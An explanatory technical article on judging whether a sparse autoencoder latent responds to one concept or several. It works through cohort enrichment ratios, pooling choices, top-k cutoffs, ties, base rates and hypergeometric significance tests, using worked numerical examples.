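# Cohort enrichment and representative diversity: testing whether a sparse autoencoder latent responds to one concept or several

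## Sparse autoencoder latents and the question of one concept or several

Cohort enrichment and representative diversity are two measurements that help researchers judge whether one unit of a sparse autoencoder responds to a single concept or to several. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image classifier. It converts that activity, a long list of numbers, into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries of the longer list latents, or often "features", and hope that each one stands for something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or a language.

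Whether a latent responds to one concept or several has practical consequences. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, set a latent labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero so that a search system would stop favouring sentences about safety. If that latent had also responded to an unrelated subject, other searches would have changed too, in ways nobody reading the label would expect.

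### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take one input, for example one token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence. The larger model's activations at a chosen layer form a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The SAE has $n$ latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. In the baseline design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$:

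$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Entry $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on this input, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction. If only latents 3 and 9 are active, with activations 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ plus 2.0 times column 3 plus 0.5 times column 9.

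Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty makes the code sparse, because the loss is lowest when the SAE reconstructs each input from few latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

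### Why neurons mix concepts

Researchers first tried reading the larger network's own neurons, which would be simpler, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model they trained, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

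One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property its own combination of neurons, as long as few of the properties occur together. Each neuron then takes part in many combinations, so it responds to many different properties. An SAE seemed a natural remedy because it has more latents than the layer has neurons and is trained to use only a few of them at a time. If each property has its own direction in the activations, a latent could learn that direction.

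Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. An SAE is trained on reconstruction error instead, which need not reward mixing in this way.

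The early results were encouraging. One of the paper's authors scored 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. Anything scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median activation range for latents scored 12. These scores were one person's judgement on a small sample, and Bricken and colleagues did not believe that their latents were completely free of mixing.

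### Reading the strongest inputs

Latents have no labels after training, so someone has to write them. The usual procedure is to run the larger model and the SAE on a large collection of inputs, record the latent's activation on each, read the $k$ inputs with the highest activations (the latent's top-$k$ set), and write a short phrase for what they share. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 inputs. They labeled one latent "Golden Gate Bridge" because essentially all of its strongest activations came from mentions of the bridge.

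The letter $k$ has a second, unrelated use in this field. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the others to zero. In a table with one row per input and one column per latent, the $k$ of a TopK SAE limits how many entries survive in each row, whereas a top-$k$ set collects the $k$ largest entries in one column. Shin and Kim use both, with an SAE that keeps 32 latents per sentence and labels based on the 10 or 20 sentences that activate each latent most strongly. The safest way to avoid confusion is to call the number of latents per input the sparsity budget, as *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) does, and to keep $k$ for the number of inputs in the top-$k$ set.

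Reading works well for a handful of latents, but an SAE usually has 16,384 to 262,144 of them, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In that study, three researchers with experience in interpretability used a purpose-built visual tool to label latents in an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. In about two hours of labelling, each of them inspected 85 to 106 latents closely enough to assign a final category. At that pace, one person would need between 340 and 395 hours to get through all 16,384.

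The experts also disagreed with each other. Pairs of experts scored between 0.48 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are rough because only 33 latents had labels from more than one expert. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they chose between the labels "well-explained" and "noisy activation", which is close to the choice between one concept and several. A latent is "well-explained" if its examples share a pattern that the explanation captures, and a "noisy activation" if its examples have no coherent pattern.

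A suggested explanation can also sway a reader. One expert read the machine-written summary "missing" before looking at a latent's examples, found few matches, and marked the explanation as inadequate. After looking more closely, the expert saw that the examples did fit, through phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision.

Even careful labels tend to be coarse. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 latents that experts had annotated by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. Seventy latents had an additional note, and 39 of those notes contained hedges like "mostly" or "except".

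Most projects now use a language model to interpret the examples that activate a latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical set-up, in which the model receives 40 examples of 32 tokens each, drawn from different levels of activation, and writes an explanation. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), even a method that revises each explanation four times costs about $6 per thousand latents with a small model. But a language model usually checks the explanations too, and Kim and colleagues point out that its errors can then pass unnoticed. It would be useful to add a count that does not depend on a person or a model interpreting the examples.

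### Does a shared word count as one concept?

A monosemantic latent responds to one concept, while a mixed, or polysemantic, latent responds to several unrelated ones. These definitions are harder to apply than they look.

Shin and Kim trained their SAE on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, each converted by a model called E5 into a vector of 1,024 numbers. One of the SAE's 12,288 latents, latent 1427, responds to the word "Ajax". Of the three sentences they print for it, one is about a football club winning a tie 4–1 on aggregate, one is about the renaming of a ship in 1869, and one is about the Greek hero of the Trojan War. Shin and Kim label the latent "Ajax" and mark it polysemantic.

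Someone could fairly object that the latent detects only one thing, a name, since "sentences containing the name Ajax" describes all three examples exactly. Shin and Kim seem to accept this kind of description elsewhere in the same SAE. Latent 11 responds to a sentence about software called Rosetta and another about a school called Rosemont, and they give it a single entity label, "Rosetta & Rose Entities". Latent 230 responds to the number 21, whether as a player's shirt number or a count of deaths, and they classify it as a token pattern. By the standard they apply to Ajax, latent 11 at least looks mixed.

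Whether a latent counts as one concept or several depends on what it is used for. A latent for the name is one concept to someone studying how a model processes spelling, but at least three to someone who wants to remove football from search results, since switching the latent off would presumably affect the ship and the hero as well.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) treats different meanings of a word as different concepts. It uses "polysemous" for a word with several meanings and "polysemantic" for a unit with several functions, and tests whether SAEs separate a word's meanings. The test uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as "space" for the cosmos and "space"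 for a gap between teeth. An SAE does well if the same latent is strongest in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and a different one is strongest when the meaning changes. This worked for "space". The strongest latent in the first context favoured words such as "flight" and "gravity", and the strongest in the second favoured "Layout" and "vacated". The Ajax latent would fail this test if it were the strongest latent in all three of its sentences.

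Such failures appear to be common. In SAEs for the language model GPT-2, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18–32% of the active latents in each layer do not distinguish between meanings of the same word. Increasing the number of latents from 32,000 to 128,000 barely changed this share. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that every such latent mixes several concepts. Among the neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs share a word form and do not involve a genuinely different concept. That figure applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect shared word forms rather than different concepts.

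The Golden Gate Bridge latent is the reverse case. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the latent fired strongly each time. The inputs shared almost no words, but most people would say they concern one thing. A test based on shared words would therefore wrongly count the bridge latent as responding to several concepts and the Ajax latent as responding to one.

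Whether something counts as one concept also depends partly on how many latents the SAE has. A small SAE might have separate latents for blue and for square, while a larger one has a single latent for blue squares. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that latents often decompose into several parts. A latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

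Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, find no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. They show one latent from an image SAE that responds to islands and musical instruments, and another that responds to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The second latent is more mixed than the first according to their score, but less mixed according to an earlier one.

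Dominant latents also mix concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest across many SAEs and found the dominant ones slightly less monosemantic, at 61.8% versus 64.1% on its main test.

### Two measures of the top inputs

Both measures can be computed automatically from the inputs that activate a latent. Cohort enrichment compares a cohort's share of the top-$k$ set with its share of all the inputs that could have entered the set. A cohort is any set of inputs with the same metadata value, such as a source, a language or a diagnosis. Representative diversity measures how varied a latent's example inputs are, by source, by metadata or by distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar inputs close together).

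Enrichment and diversity would each add information that three printed sentences cannot, though neither settles what "Ajax" means. If every sentence were labelled with its article's topic, enrichment would show whether sport supplies far more of the top sentences than its share of Wikipedia would predict. Diversity would show whether the top sentences come from many articles or from one. If ten top sentences all came from the football club's page, the latent would seem to respond to a single concept, even if it also responded to the ship.

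"Cohort enrichment" and "representative diversity" are descriptive names without standard definitions. Enrichment in particular means different things in different studies. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies single-cell models, takes the 20 genes with the highest average activation for a latent and tests statistically whether known biological groups are over-represented among them. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) compares how many proteins activate a latent in a group of interest and in a contrasting group, without using a top-$k$ set. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a related measure called class purity, the fraction of a latent's activating images that belong to their most common class.

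Definitions of diversity vary just as much. *Beyond the Hard Budget* also scores how similar a latent's activating images are to one another. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) builds diversity into its test by showing a judge ten strong examples, each from a different document. A latent can pass only if one concept explains at least six of them. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* uses almost the same terms for a different task, choosing which data to train a model on. A figure for either measure is hard to interpret without its formula, pool of inputs and value of $k$.

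## How top-k cohort enrichment is computed

Computing cohort enrichment starts from a latent's top-$k$ set and a count of how many of its inputs belong to each cohort. Suppose a researcher has ranked a pool of $N$ inputs, $N_c$ of them from cohort $c$, and $n_c$ of the top $k$ come from that cohort. A working definition of the enrichment ratio is then

$$E_k(c) = \frac{n_c/k}{N_c/N}$$

The denominator is the cohort's base rate. A ratio of 1 means the cohort is equally common among the top inputs and in the pool, and a ratio of 0 means it is missing from the top inputs.

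A pool of 10,000 documents might contain 5,000 news articles, 3,000 forum posts, 1,500 medical abstracts and 500 court opinions. With $k = 50$, a random selection would contain 25 news articles and 2.5 court opinions on average. If one latent, the "court latent", has 30 court opinions in its top 50, opinions make up 0.60 of its top set and 0.05 of the pool, so the enrichment ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12. If another latent, the "news latent", has 40 news articles in its top 50, its ratio for news is only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, although a single document type makes up more of its top set.

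Enrichment can also be calculated by dividing the percentage of court opinions that are in the top set by the percentage of all documents that are in it. The court latent's top set contains 30 of the 500 opinions, or 6%, and 50 of the 10,000 documents, or 0.5%. Dividing 6 by 0.5 gives 12 again. The other 94% of the court opinions lie outside the top set.

In *Sparse Dictionary Learning for Measure-Valued Data via Linearized Optimal Transport*, Mallery, Aeron and Murphy (2026) used this kind of ratio for n-grams (short sequences of words or symbols) instead of cohorts. They learned 512 "atoms", which serve as latents, from about 80,000 documents in the Pile, a large text collection. For each atom, they took the documents that activate it most and divided the share of those documents containing a given n-gram by the share of the whole corpus containing it. This is the enrichment ratio above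 if "contains this n-gram" is treated as a metadata value.

For the n-gram "x^2", the ratio was 133.82 for atom 407 and 0 for atoms 134 and 263. All three atoms' top documents came entirely from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, so counting sources could not have distinguished them. Mallery and colleagues read atom 407's top documents and found mostly posts from StackExchange's mathematics site.

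The ratio of 133.82 is harder to interpret without the counts behind it. If all 100 top documents contained "x^2", the ratio would imply that about 600 documents in the corpus contain it. But one top document out of 100, with six in the corpus, would give almost the same ratio. The zeros are weak evidence too, because a ratio of 133.82 is only possible if fewer than 1% of documents contain "x^2", so 100 random documents would often contain none. Reports of an enrichment ratio should therefore include $n_c$ and $k$. A significance test can assess whether a given count could easily have arisen by chance.

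Drug researchers call the same ratio the "enrichment factor". A program ranks many molecules by how well it predicts they will bind to a target, and the researchers check whether known active molecules are concentrated near the top. For example, *Acute Myeloid Leukemia(AML) proteins for in silico drug design* computes the enrichment factor for the top 3% of the ranking.

### Logarithms and odds ratios

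Researchers often take the logarithm of the ratio, usually to base 2. In base 2, the court latent scores 3.58 and the news latent 0.68. The logarithm makes over- and under-representation symmetric around zero, so a cohort twice as common as expected scores +1 and one that is half as common scores −1. With the raw ratio, all under-represented cohorts fall between 0 and 1.

If a cohort has no inputs in the top set, its enrichment is zero and has no finite logarithm. Adding a small constant can avoid this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares how often a latent activates above a threshold on reasoning text and on other text, and adds 0.01 to both frequencies before dividing. A latent active on 50% of reasoning samples and 5% of other samples scores 0.51/0.06 = 8.5, close to the unadjusted ratio of 10. A latent active on 0.5% of reasoning samples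 and no other samples scores 0.015/0.01 = 1.5, although its unadjusted ratio is infinite. The constant therefore lowers the ranking of rarely active latents, however specific they are.

The odds ratio is a different comparison. It divides the odds of belonging to the cohort inside the top set by the odds outside it:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{n_c/(k-n_c)}{(N_c-n_c)/(N-N_c-k+n_c)}$$

For the court latent, the top set has 30 opinions and 20 other documents, and the rest of the pool has 470 opinions and 9,480 others, so the odds ratio is (30/20)/(470/9,480), or about 30. For the news latent, the odds ratio is (40/10)/(4,960/4,990), or about 4. The same counts gave 12 and 1.6 earlier.

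*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* uses the base-2 logarithm of an odds ratio to compare protein regions with a known function to contrasting regions, and keeps the 30 highest-scoring of 16,384 latents. An odds ratio has the same value whether it compares the odds of firing between cohorts or the odds of cohort membership between firing and non-firing inputs, so the main difference from a top-$k$ calculation is that a weak activation counts as much as a strong one.

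An odds ratio has no upper limit, and the formula divides by zero if all 50 top documents are from one cohort. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. The odds ratio is then about 102 if the top documents are all news and about 2,130 if they are all court opinions, but both figures depend heavily on the choice of 0.5.

### The ceiling on the ratio

A cohort's share of the top set cannot exceed 1, so its enrichment ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its base rate. In the example pool, the ceiling is 20 for court opinions, 6.7 for medical abstracts, 3.3 for forum posts and 2 for news. Even a latent that responds only to news cannot match the court latent's ratio of 12. Sorting latents by their highest raw ratio therefore tends to put those associated with small cohorts first.

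When the cohort has fewer than $k$ members, the ceiling is lower still, at $N/k$. This happens easily with fine-grained metadata. The single-cell study *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* examined 3,000 cells of 56 types, or about 54 cells per type on average. With $k = 100$, a type with 54 cells could reach a ratio of at most 30, although its base rate alone would allow 55.6.

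Drug researchers face the same difficulty, since enrichment factors depend on how many active molecules the collection contains. *ES-Screen* handles it by reporting the number of active molecules found as a percentage of the maximum possible. By this measure the court latent scores 60 and the news latent 80, which reverses their order. But when the cohort is larger than $k$, this formula doesn't account for the base rate, so a random top set would score about 50 for news and about 5 for court opinions.

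Mallery and colleagues' "source purity" has the same limitation. It is the share of an atom's labelled top documents that come from their most common source. If those documents were all news or all court opinions, purity would be 1.00 either way, although the share of news would be 2 times its base rate and the share of court opinions 20 times.

A simple alternative, offered here as a working definition, is to measure how far the cohort's share has moved from its base rate $b$ towards 1:

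$$\frac{n_c/k - b}{1-b}$$

This score is 0 when the cohort's share of the top set equals its base rate and 1 when the cohort fills the top set. The court latent scores 0.58 and the news latent 0.60. The scores are close because each top set contains roughly 40% of the out-of-cohort documents expected by chance. The news latent has 10 documents that are not news, compared with 25 expected, and the court latent has 20 that are not court opinions, compared with 47.5 expected.

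Normalising the logarithm of the enrichment ratio works less well, because cohorts of different sizes would still have different maximum scores. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between being in the cohort and being in the top set, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalised version to find pairs of latents that occur together. Applied to cohorts, this version divides $\log_2 E_k(c)$ by $-\log_2(n_c/N)$. A top set of 50 court opinions would score 0.57, and one of 50 news articles would score 0.13.

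Raw ratios are still useful for comparing latents on the same cohort with the same $k$, because every latent then has the same base rate and ceiling.

### Choosing the unit

Before ranking inputs, the researcher has to decide what counts as one input. SAEs for language models produce a code for every token, and those for image models often produce one for every image patch, but metadata usually describes something larger, such as a document, a whole image or a patient.

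Ranking tokens instead of documents changes the base rates, sometimes drastically. Suppose each news article in the example pool has 500 tokens, each forum post 100, each medical abstract 250 and each court opinion 5,000. Court opinions are then 5% of the documents but 44% of the tokens. If 60% of a latent's top tokens came from court opinions, the correct ratio would be 0.60/0.44, or about 1.4. Dividing by the document base rate would give 12, which is nearly nine times too high.

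When the unit is small, one source can also fill the top set. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides each image into 256 patches and measures what fraction of a latent's top 16 patches belong to a given class, such as "person". All 16 could in principle come from one photograph. In a later test on identifying butterfly subspecies, the researchers reduced each image to a single number.

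Medical data can have a further level, because several scans may come from one person. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, trained SAEs on 13,218 brain scans from 1,974 people, an average of 6.7 scans each. A handful of people could therefore take up most of the top places in a ranking of scans. To predict from the latents who would develop Alzheimer's disease, Nerrise and colleagues kept only each person's latest available scan. Using one scan per person would also suit an enrichment count, but the researcher would need to decide which date's diagnosis defines the cohort, because a diagnosis can change. Of the 926 people in the study with mild cognitive impairment, 343 went on to develop Alzheimer's.

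### Pooling activations

If the unit is larger than a token or patch, the researcher must combine many activations into one score. This step, called pooling, can change which documents enter the top set. Consider three documents and one latent:

| Document | Activations above zero | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 100 tokens | 5 tokens at 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |
| News article, 500 tokens | 90 tokens at 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 90 |
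| Court opinion, 5,000 tokens | 10 tokens at 8 | 8 | 0.016 | 80 |

The court opinion ranks first by maximum, the forum post by mean and the news article by sum.

Maximum pooling suits a concept that appears briefly, since one strong mention is enough. Jiang and colleagues use it to turn each document into a list of 65,536 scores, one per latent. However, longer documents have more chances to contain a high activation. If every token had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of activating a latent above some level, a 100-token post would reach that level 9.5% of the time and a 5,000-token opinion 99.3% of the time. A latent with no connection to law could then appear enriched for court opinions. In its tests of where proteins are found in the cell, the protein study reduced this problem by drawing its contrasting regions from sequences of matched length.

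Taking the mean removes the advantage of longer texts but dilutes brief mentions, as the court opinion in the table shows. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* uses this dilution.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers average the language model's activations over a span of text before training the SAE, so that details of individual tokens cancel out and broad properties such as topic remain. Averaging a latent's activations after the SAE is a different operation, but it should favour concepts present throughout the text for a similar reason.

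Summing a latent's activations across a document's tokens raises its score each time it activates. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE codes to build a search index, found that sums gave slightly but consistently better results than maximums. It attributes this to the maximum discarding repeated, weaker activations that also carry evidence. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a variant that keeps only the strongest few latents on each token before summing. A latent that is often active but never among the strongest on any token would then score zero for the whole document.

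No pooling rule has proved best for every purpose. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared three on the language model Gemma-3-27B, in a study of how latents respond when a text changes language, script or wording. Scores based on the maximum were all close to 1.0, and scores based on the mean varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last token's activations clearly separated the test conditions from their baselines. For enrichment, it is sensible to compute the ratio with both the maximum and the mean. If court opinions are enriched under only one of them, document length is the first thing to check.

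### Choosing k

The enrichment ratio usually falls as $k$ grows, because the top set takes in weaker activations and begins to resemble the pool. When $k = N$, the top set is the pool and every ratio is exactly 1. The court latent might behave as follows:

| $k$ | Court opinions in top set | Enrichment ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| 200 | 60 | 6 | 20 |
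| 1,000 | 120 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the top 10 documents would conclude that the latent responds only to court opinions. That description is accurate for those 10, but 70% of the top 200 are something else.

Small values of $k$ also make the ratio sensitive to single documents. At $k = 10$, one more court opinion raises the ratio by 2, and at $k = 50$ by 0.4. Large values give steadier ratios but can hide a narrow concept among weak activations. There is no standard value. Mallery and colleagues used 100 documents out of about 80,000, or roughly 0.1%, while ES-Screen reports results for the top 1% and 5%. Unlike a fixed percentage, a fixed number of documents becomes a more extreme sample as the pool grows, so the top 50 of ten million documents are much more extreme than the top 50 of 10,000. Computing the ratio at several values of $k$ takes almost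 no extra computation once the documents are ranked, and a short table like the one above is more informative than any single row.

Another option is to let each latent set its own cutoff. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a study of a model trained on single-cell data, does this with the participation ratio. If $F_i$ is the latent's average activation on gene $i$, the number of genes to keep is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i F_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i F_i^4}$$

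If $n$ genes all have activation $a$ and the rest have zero, the numerator is $(na^2)^2 = n^2a^4$ and the denominator is $na^4$, so the result is $n$, or 1 if only one gene is active. Doubling every activation does not change the result, because the numerator and denominator both grow sixteenfold. Across the SAE's 5,120 latents, the median result was about 25 genes, with a long tail reaching into the thousands.

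The same formula works for documents. Suppose the court latent has an activation of 5 on its 30 court opinions, 1 on the other 20 documents in its top set, and zero elsewhere. The sum of squares is 770 and the sum of fourth powers is 18,770, so the participation ratio is 770²/18,770, or about 32. Keeping the top 32 documents leaves 30 court opinions and 2 others, which raises the enrichment ratio from 12 to 18.75. The cutoff removes most of the weak activations, as intended, but also most of the evidence that the latent responds to anything other than court opinions. This makes it harder to tell whether the latent is mixed.

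With this cutoff, 64% of the latents were significantly enriched for at least one known biological category, compared with about 34% of the model's own neurons. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports the same percentages. Neither source compares the participation ratio with a fixed $k$, so the result is stronger evidence for the SAE than for this choice of cutoff.

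Latents can also be scored without a cutoff. In the butterfly test, the researchers used "selectivity", which is based on the whole ranking. Selectivity is $2\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the probability that a random image from one group has a higher activation than a random image from the other, counting ties as half. It is 0 when the groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. For each of three pairs of lookalike butterflies, 60% to 100% of the five highest-scoring latents matched wing traits that experts already use to tell the two apart.

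Whole-ranking scores of this kind depend less on how common each group is, as *Evaluating the Predictivity of Virtual Screening for Abl Kinase Inhibitors* notes in comparing a related measure with enrichment factors. But they can miss narrow latents. For example, a latent might fire on 12 of the 500 court opinions and on nothing else. Court opinions would be enriched 20 times among the inputs it fires on, the maximum possible. But its selectivity for court opinions against everything else would be only 0.024, because the other 488 opinions tie with the rest of the pool at zero.

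Conversely, a method can produce a pure top-k set and still match the class as a whole poorly. When the same researchers tested several methods on photographs of everyday scenes, a simple clustering method called k-means had purer top-16 sets than a standard SAE (0.795 against 0.748). But its mean average precision, which takes the full ranking into account, was 0.031, compared with 0.224 for the SAE.

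### Ties and latents that rarely fire

When $k = 50$, the latent that fires on only 12 documents doesn't fill the top set. The other 38 places go to documents with an activation of exactly zero, and 9,988 documents are tied at that value. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so the ratios can depend on how the file is ordered. If the file begins with news articles, the top set will contain 12 court opinions and 38 news articles, for ratios of 4.8 and 1.52. If it begins with court opinions, all 50 places go to opinions and their ratio is 20. Breaking ties at random gives opinions a ratio of about 5.5 on average.

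The better rule is to admit only inputs with an activation above zero and divide by the number admitted. The ratio is then 20, based on 12 documents, and the report should give both numbers. It also makes sense to require a minimum number of inputs before reporting a ratio. The common distinction between "dead" and "alive" latents does not set this minimum, since Nerrise and colleagues, for example, count a latent as alive if it fires on a single input. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for writing text that activates chosen latents, excludes latents that fire less than 0.001% or more than 2% of the time because their results could be hard to interpret. For enrichment, the lower limit has to suit the pool. In a pool of 10,000 documents, a latent must fire on at least 0.5% of them to fill a top set of 50.

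Ties above zero are less common, but exact copies of a document receive identical scores. Documents that begin with the same words can also tie, because in a language model that processes text from left to right, the activations on a shared opening do not depend on what follows. For example, hundreds of court opinions could tie if maximum pooling picks a token from the standard heading they share. When tied inputs fall on both sides of the cutoff at $k$, the researcher can include all of them and enlarge $k$, or average the count over random orderings of the tied inputs.

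### Taking the base rate from the ranked pool

The base rate represents the cohort's expected share of the top set if activation were unrelated to the cohort, so it must be calculated from the inputs that were actually ranked. Filters are a common source of error. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, could analyse only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens because of a software limit. Suppose a similar limit removed 400 of the 500 court opinions from the example pool and no other documents. The ranked pool would have 9,600 documents, including 100 court opinions, for a base rate of 1.04%. A latent with 5 opinions in its top 50 would have an enrichment ratio of 9.6. Using the original base rate of 5% would give a ratio of only 2, making a strong association look weak.

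The formula does not use the composition of the SAE's training data either. In the test on everyday scenes, the researchers trained their SAEs on ImageNet and evaluated them on ADE20K, so the base rates for that evaluation would have to come from ADE20K.

The same principle applies to comparing two groups rather than comparing one group with a whole pool. The protein researchers looked for latents associated with switching genes on or off by comparing active protein segments with 4,920 inactive ones from the same laboratory experiment. Segments from elsewhere might have differed in length or in how they were selected, and a latent that responded to those differences would have looked enriched.

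If the top-set count excludes unlabelled documents, as in Mallery and colleagues' purity scores, the base rate must exclude them too. Label errors matter most in small top sets. In the butterfly study, the highest-ranked image for one species on one of the latents was a mislabelled member of the other species.

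## Telling enrichment from chance

Some cohorts will be over-represented in a latent's top set by chance, even if its activation is unrelated to document type, just as 50 coin flips rarely give exactly 25 heads. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of finding at least as many inputs from the cohort as were observed if activation were unrelated to cohort membership (the null hypothesis).

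### The hypergeometric test

If the null holds and the inputs are independent, the top set is equivalent to $k$ inputs drawn at random from the pool without replacement. The number of inputs from cohort $c$ then follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=n_c}^{\min(k,\,N_c)} \frac{\binom{N_c}{i}\binom{N-N_c}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Each term is the number of ways to choose $k$ inputs with exactly $i$ from the cohort, divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ inputs. The sum includes the observed count and all larger counts, because larger counts would be stronger evidence of enrichment.

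In the pool of 10,000 documents, the court latent has 30 court opinions in its top 50, where chance would give 2.5 on average (p ≈ $7 \times 10^{-27}$). The news latent has 40 news articles in its top 50, where chance would give 25. Only about one random set of 50 documents in 88,000 would contain 40 or more news articles (p ≈ 0.000011), even though the enrichment ratio is just 1.6.

Many researchers use Fisher's exact test for the same purpose. Its one-sided version gives exactly the same p-value, as Rivals, Personnaz and colleagues explain in *Enrichment or depletion of a GO category within a class of genes* (2007). They also reviewed gene-enrichment software and found a program that offered the two tests as alternatives and returned different results for them, which should be impossible with the same settings.

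Approximating the p-value is less safe than computing it exactly. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* describes a common approximation, which subtracts the expected count from the observed count, divides by the standard deviation and reads the p-value from a normal distribution. This works well for the news latent because the expected count is large. It is much less accurate for a latent that fires in 6 of the study's 101 sequences from the nuclear pore complex and in 1% of its 100,000 comparison sequences. Chance would give about one firing among the 101. The approximation gives a p-value of about 0.0000007, while the exact value is about 0.0006, nearly 900 times larger. The exact test takes little computation, so there is not much reason to approximate.

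Rivals and colleagues generally recommend two-sided tests, which also detect depletion, where a cohort is rarer than expected by chance. Depletion is harder to interpret in a top set. A random top 50 contains no court opinions about 8% of the time, so even a count of zero is not significant at the usual 5% level.

A large cohort can seem depleted only because another cohort is enriched. If the court latent's other 20 top documents are a random mix of the remaining types, 10 or 11 of them will be news articles. Ten news articles out of 50 is as unlikely as 40 out of 50, so news would seem depleted, although the latent responds to it no differently than to other non-legal documents. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, call tests of this kind "competitive" because they compare each group with all the others. Removing court opinions from both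 the top set and the pool before testing the other cohorts solves the problem here.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

Testing each of an SAE's 16,384 latents against each of four cohorts requires 65,536 tests. If no latent were related to any cohort and each test had a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, about 3,277 tests would still pass.

The actual number of false positives would be somewhat lower because document counts are whole numbers. A random top 50 contains five or more court opinions 10% of the time and six or more 3.8% of the time, so a 5% limit requires at least six. Similar gaps for the other cohorts bring the expected number of false positives down to about 2,400. To reduce this loss of sensitivity, Rivals and colleagues recommend the "mid-P-value", which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In their example with 20 genes, it lowers the one-sided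 p-value from 0.078 to 0.042. However, the false-positive rate can then slightly exceed 5%.

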